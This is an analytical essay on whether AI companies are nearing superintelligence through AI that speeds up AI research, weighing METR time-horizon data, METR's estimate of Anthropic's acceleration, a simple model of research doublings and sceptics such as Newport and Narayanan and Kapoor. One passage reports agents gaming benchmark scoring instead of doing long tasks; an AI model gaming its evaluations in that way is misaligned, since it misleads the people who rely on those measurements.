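People who expected rapid progress have recently forecast AI capabilities more accurately than people who expected little. This is weaker evidence about superintelligence than it looks, because extending past trends would have produced much of the same record. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual superforecasters nor individual specialists did better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

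Suppose Ivy and Jack both predicted every major AI result up to 2026. Ivy expects AI to speed up its own development until progress explodes in 2029. Jack expects progress to slow in 2028, when the next generation of data centres becomes too expensive. Their records are identical, so they give no reason to prefer either forecast. A question on which they already disagree would help, and the most useful one is how much AI speeds up AI research.

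*AI 2027* fell short on that question. At the end of 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was speeding up progress in AI software by about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start of the year. AI Futures Project explained that the two had set their starting point too high because METR hadn't yet published its trial, so they may have been closer on how fast the speed-up would grow than on how large it was. The scenario has AI making progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

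## How the claims fare on the evidence of late 2026

In November 2026, METR estimated from a broad index of tests that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. This matches the figure of 1.9 in the *AI 2027* scenario, but the match is partly luck, because the scenario's figure counts only what AI adds to progress in software, while METR's covers progress from every source at one company. Still, the estimate makes the companies' claims harder to dismiss than they were a year earlier.

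Those claims rest on an argument with four steps:

1. AI does more and more of the work of AI research.
2. This makes AI improve faster.
3. The speed-up sustains itself, because better AI does better research.
4. The process leads to AI that far exceeds people at virtually every cognitive task.

The evidence is strong for the first step and gets weaker with each one after it.

### AI as a research worker

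Time horizons are the best-known evidence for the first step. METR introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to their results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%), and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

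From 2019 to 2025, the best model's horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, one hour would have grown to about 47 in the 20 months after March 2025. But the 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so comparing it with the March 2025 figure doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

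METR's measure is least reliable for long tasks. For the version released in January 2026, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated how long the rest would take. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes a later review in which METR found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on such tasks were illegitimate, for example because an agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the work.

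Forecasters have struggled with this uncertainty too. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this forecast much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been between 5 and 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the old and new tasks are comparable, her first forecast now looks about right.

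A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent can replace an employee for 27 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project would probably finish sooner. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work.

Reliability is another limit. In early 2026 the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, but only 1.5 hours at 80%. This implies that b is about 2/3, which would put the 99% horizon at about 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it properly would take far more tasks.

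Running an agent several times on the same task helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent chance of success. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to the length of its horizon, it always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third. Ten attempts would therefore raise its success rate from a half to about two-thirds, whereas ten independent attempts with a 50% chance each would almost always include a success. Even the smaller gain would require someone to be able to tell which attempts had worked.

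OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures something closer to real research, the tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents. In October, agents working without help finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success ranged from 79% for checking on training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, and that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

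Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict the famous graphs. He calculates that, at 80% success, projections based on METR's work give time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI found for the same models on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. For the best models on 1 September, he compares a projected horizon of 26.7 hours with an OpenAI figure that works out to about 12 minutes.

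That last comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 26.7 hours is a time horizon estimated from general test scores, without timing anyone. METR's measured horizon of 27 hours is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about an eighth as long, it is roughly three and a half hours, or 17 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining gap must exist because METR's human testers are new to each task, and some because nobody could have completed certain real tasks as described, an objection Naam himself discusses. But the gap is probably still large. Time horizons are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how much of a researcher's job it can do today.

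### Choosing what to work on

Favaro and Clark of Anthropic identified research judgement as the missing part of the loop, and METR's newer results suggest that models are still weak at it. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the likely reason. Developers improve models largely by rewarding them for success, a method called reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer at once, and nobody can check that quickly whether a new research direction was a good idea.

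The first step is largely established. AI does much of the routine work of AI research and a growing part of the skilled work, but its performance is uneven and it makes frequent mistakes.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence for the second step. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They compared the pace of model improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

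| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1–2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

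METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The speed-up surprised even people who take this scenario seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released.

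A deeper problem with "twice as fast" is that it requires a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree does on a thermometer. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has such a scale for AI. A computer that doubles in speed every year improves at a constant rate if one counts doublings, but at an increasing rate if one counts calculations per second. An index of test scores could make steady progress look like acceleration in the same way.

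Lewis's objection applies more to the size of the change than to its existence. A smooth change of scale can stretch or bend a line on a graph, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner, so an abrupt change of pace in October 2025 would show up on any such scale. But the graph has so few models that a sharp corner is hard to tell from a gentle bend.

### What Anthropic published and what it cut

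METR agreed to let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the assessment, as long as METR could say when this had happened. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Its stated reason was to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to combine it.

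Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on the central question, and METR admits that this isn't ideal. It has an interest in staying on good terms with the companies that let it in, although it acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticised the redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong, but the assessment only partly meets the test of outside measurement, because an independent body measured the speed-up and nobody else can check the result.

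The assessment also showed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in its public risk report in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

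METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. That would mean the public report had understated the acceleration. This counts against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates self-improvement to sell shares, since a company trying to impress investors would have rounded 1.97 up rather than down. Anthropic is still not a neutral witness, because crossing the threshold invites closer scrutiny and its safety policy may therefore have given it a reason to stay below.

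In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

### Activity and progress

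More agent activity at OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean more research progress. In September, OpenAI reported that agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI itself wrote in a September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

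Counting code has the same problem. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output, and Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work as a result. If researchers originally spent half their time on other work, such as thinking and testing, and every extra line of code needed the usual amount of that work, output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Some of it will be useful, but on average it is probably worth less than the code they used to write. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model.

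The second step is probably true at Anthropic. The speed-up is uncertain in size and covers only tasks with clear answers, and the evidence from other companies is weaker.

### A model of the loop

The third step depends on a contest between two effects. Better AI makes research easier, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to find. A simple model shows how the contest could go either way. Assume that AI does all the research, and that each doubling in the quality of AI software makes the AI researchers twice as productive. Assume also that each doubling takes d times as much research as the last. Then

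time for the next doubling / time for the last one = d / 2^a

The exponent a measures how much research depends on labour, meaning thinking and programming, rather than on computing power for experiments. It is 1 if only labour matters and 1/2 if the two matter equally, in which case the model treats the supply of computing as fixed.

If the ratio is below 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress explodes. If it is 1, growth is steady and exponential. If it is above 1, progress slows down even as the AI gets better at research.

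Suppose d is 1.5, so that each doubling takes 50% more research than the one before, and the first doubling takes six months.

| What research depends on | Later doublings | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour only | Each takes 25% less time | 23 months |
| Labour only, but no doubling can take less than two months | They speed up, then stay at two months | 28 months |
| Labour and a fixed supply of computing, equally | Each takes 6% more time | 79 months |

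Discoveries get harder at the same rate in all three rows. A thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about two years if only labour matters and more than six if experiments matter as much as labour.

The middle row is for experiments that take a minimum amount of time however clever the researchers are, such as a long training run. This minimum prevents an explosion in the strict sense, because progress can't keep getting faster forever. But a doubling every two months is still a 64-fold improvement each year, so anyone worried about losing control would find little comfort in the limit.

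Better software might also stretch the supply of computing. If researchers can train an equally good model with half the computing, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. That would push the third row back towards the first, but only if experiments on small models predict what happens in large ones. If a company has to test its ideas on models close to the size of its best, each experiment needs more computing as those models grow, and the savings disappear. People who expect an explosion and people who don't often disagree about whether small experiments are enough.

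Nobody has measured d for AI research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) estimated that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, which makes d roughly 1.15, low enough for an explosion even if computing matters as much as labour. But chip-makers also spent far more on equipment, so the true figure for chips is higher, and the figure for AI software may be quite different.

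### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. AI improves both because companies use more computing for training and because researchers find better methods for using it. If each originally supplied half of the progress, and computing still grows at the same rate, those methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because both METR's estimate and the share of the speed-up that comes from AI are uncertain.

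Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI hasn't supplied more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the increase in software progress, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes labour four to nine times as fast. A year of faster progress has also used up easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, which she compares to researchers having ten days for every day outside. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

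The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because self-reports are a poor check. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds of research instead of half, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to five.

By the same sums, doubling the pace of progress again, to four times its old level, would require software to improve seven times as fast as it used to, if training computing kept growing as before. Labour would then need a 49-fold speed-up, more than five times the ninefold speed-up needed for the first doubling, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. AI may well supply that boost, since companies can run more and better agents every month, but the acceleration won't continue automatically.

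Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, it leads to superintelligence within a year, though she rightly calls this extrapolation naive. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which supports the extrapolation. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or what it would have counted as a bottleneck.

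The model of the loop also assumes that AI does all the research, which it currently doesn't. METR found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

A year of faster progress could be the start of a self-sustaining loop or a one-off gain from giving every researcher excellent tools. The difference should become visible in 2027. If the loop sustains itself, Anthropic's pace should rise well above twice its old level without faster growth in computing power. If the gain was a one-off, the pace should stay near its current level or fall as discoveries get harder.

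### From research to everything else

Even a self-sustaining loop might produce AI that is superb at AI research but mediocre at other things. The fourth step requires the improvement to spread to virtually every cognitive task.

The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, with a computer-checked proof. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams thinks this might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

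AI has also become good at finding weaknesses in software. Williams notes that in 2026, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used programs.

These results refute the old idea that language models can only recombine what people have already written, unless "recombine" also covers most of what mathematicians do. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning better than almost any other subject because a computer can often check whether a proof is valid. The results are weaker evidence about judgement in fields where nobody can check an answer. Models from the same period failed to design a useful evaluation for METR.

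Supporters of the fourth step reply that an AI much better than people at AI research could work on the remaining gaps itself, including how to train judgement that can't be scored automatically. This is plausible, because people acquire such judgement, and it would be strange if only a brain could. But training an AI to judge political strategy, for example, might require years of real political outcomes, and better research ability would not make those outcomes arrive sooner. The fourth step therefore depends on how much human skill an AI can acquire without waiting for real-world results.

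### "We have no idea how to create such machines"

Newport makes the bluntest case against the companies in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, that it would take many more technical innovations, and that scaling up LLMs won't come close. He considers self-improvement an old futurist idea that lets people skip the technical details.

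A year earlier, Newport had compared talk about controlling superintelligence to a lecture on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*, where other scientists would first want to know why the speaker thought anyone could clone one. The question was fair, and Newport supported it with the testable claim that the best coding models were nowhere near building advanced systems on their own, because they seemed to struggle to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. That evidence was out of date by late 2026, when Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

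He is still right that nobody can describe the design of a superintelligent machine. But LLM developers choose a training method and find out afterwards what it has produced, and they rarely know in advance how a model will do something. Nobody at Anthropic could have written a program that proves the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew the proof. Not knowing the design is therefore a weaker objection to the claim that companies are building superintelligence than it would be to a similar claim about a bridge or a cloned dinosaur, but it is a much better reason to doubt that the result would be safe.

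Newport's claim about scaling is partly aimed at a position that the companies no longer hold. They expect to keep using more computing power, but they also rely on reinforcement learning, agents and, above all, AI that finds new methods. Newport points out that many impressive AI systems, such as those that play games or drive cars, have little to do with LLMs. This point can support either side, because even if LLMs turn out to be a dead end, automated researchers built on them could still help find whatever comes next.

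Newport has better evidence for his claim that LLM abilities are "more jagged and limited" than company announcements suggest. OpenAI's own range of 25% to 79% is an example. His essays show that the third and fourth steps haven't been established, but he is more confident that they will fail than his evidence justifies.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades. After a method is invented, people still have to build products on it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff.

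Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far exceed human ability at many important tasks. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If chance decides many elections, even a superintelligence couldn't predict them. Both predictions can be tested, which makes them more useful than most sceptical claims.

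"AI as Normal Technology" fits part of the evidence from 2026. It would predict both the gap between test scores and real work at OpenAI and the weakness on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and that he welcomed the move towards testing models on such tasks.

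Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption gives better reason to doubt a sudden change in ordinary life than to doubt that superintelligence is coming. It is weakest when applied to self-improvement, because an AI company can change how it does research in months. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code in little more than a year. A hospital needs years to change how it works, because of regulation, training and the danger of mistakes. Apart from the supply of chips and electricity, the first three steps in the argument for superintelligence depend almost entirely on work inside AI companies. So AI could become superintelligent on the companies' schedule and still take decades to transform hospitals.

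### Direction, speed and scale

Williams separates these questions more clearly than most writers. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three predictions: that AI will soon automate most AI research and so speed up its own progress, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond any human, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each predicts a direction of change as well as its speed and scale. In his "responsible scepticism", Williams accepts that AI is improving quickly and that machines can in principle do whatever brains do, and doubts only the predicted speed and scale.

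He starts from the low initial probability of such an extraordinary claim. The conclusion depends on how low that probability is and how much the evidence should change it. A reader who began at 2%, and who thinks the results of 2026 are ten times as likely if the superintelligence perspective is right as if it is wrong, should now be at about 17%. A reader who began at 10% and weighs the evidence the same way should be at about 53%. This effect of different starting points helps explain why informed people still disagree so much.

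The evidence on scale favours Williams so far, since the best models remain very uneven. Recent events have mostly gone against the sceptics on speed. Time horizons are doubling about twice as fast as before 2025, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher than informed observers had expected. That doesn't refute Williams, because he is sceptical about what happens after AI takes over most of the research, and this hasn't happened yet. The pace at Anthropic in 2027 will be a fairer test. If it settles at around twice the old rate, his view will look much better than the superintelligence perspective, but if it reaches five times the old rate, his view will be hard to defend.

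### Verdicts on the four claims

**"We aim to build it"** is true of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September it announced that it had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI also says that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, so it may want the capability without intending to use it at full speed. Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI. The claim is much less clear for Meta and Microsoft, which use the word "superintelligence" for more modest products.

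**"We know a path to it"** is an overstatement. The companies know how to build AI that does much of the work of AI research, and at Anthropic this has probably sped up progress. They don't know whether the speed-up will sustain itself or whether the resulting AI would exceed people at everything, and their published evidence doesn't settle either question. They could accurately say that they have found a method that might lead to superintelligence and that it has kept working so far.

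**"It will arrive by about a certain date"** has the least support of the companies' three predictions. In the model above, plausible values give a thousandfold improvement in anywhere from two years to more than six, and other values would widen that range. Clark's forecast of a more than 60% chance that AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 is reasonable on this evidence, but so is a forecast of 20%. Superintelligence would also require the fourth step, so neither figure is a forecast of it. The evidence also doesn't justify certainty that superintelligence won't arrive by 2030.

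**"We have it, or its beginnings"** combines two claims. No company has superintelligence, because current models don't exceed people at virtually everything. They can prove the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's help, but they can't design one useful test for METR. The companies do have recursive self-improvement in the loose sense that AI is helping to build better AI, and METR has measured an effect. They don't yet have it in the strict sense, where AI designs and trains its successor without people. Whether the loose version will grow into the strict one depends mostly on d and a, which Anthropic may have begun to estimate, though it has not published any estimates.
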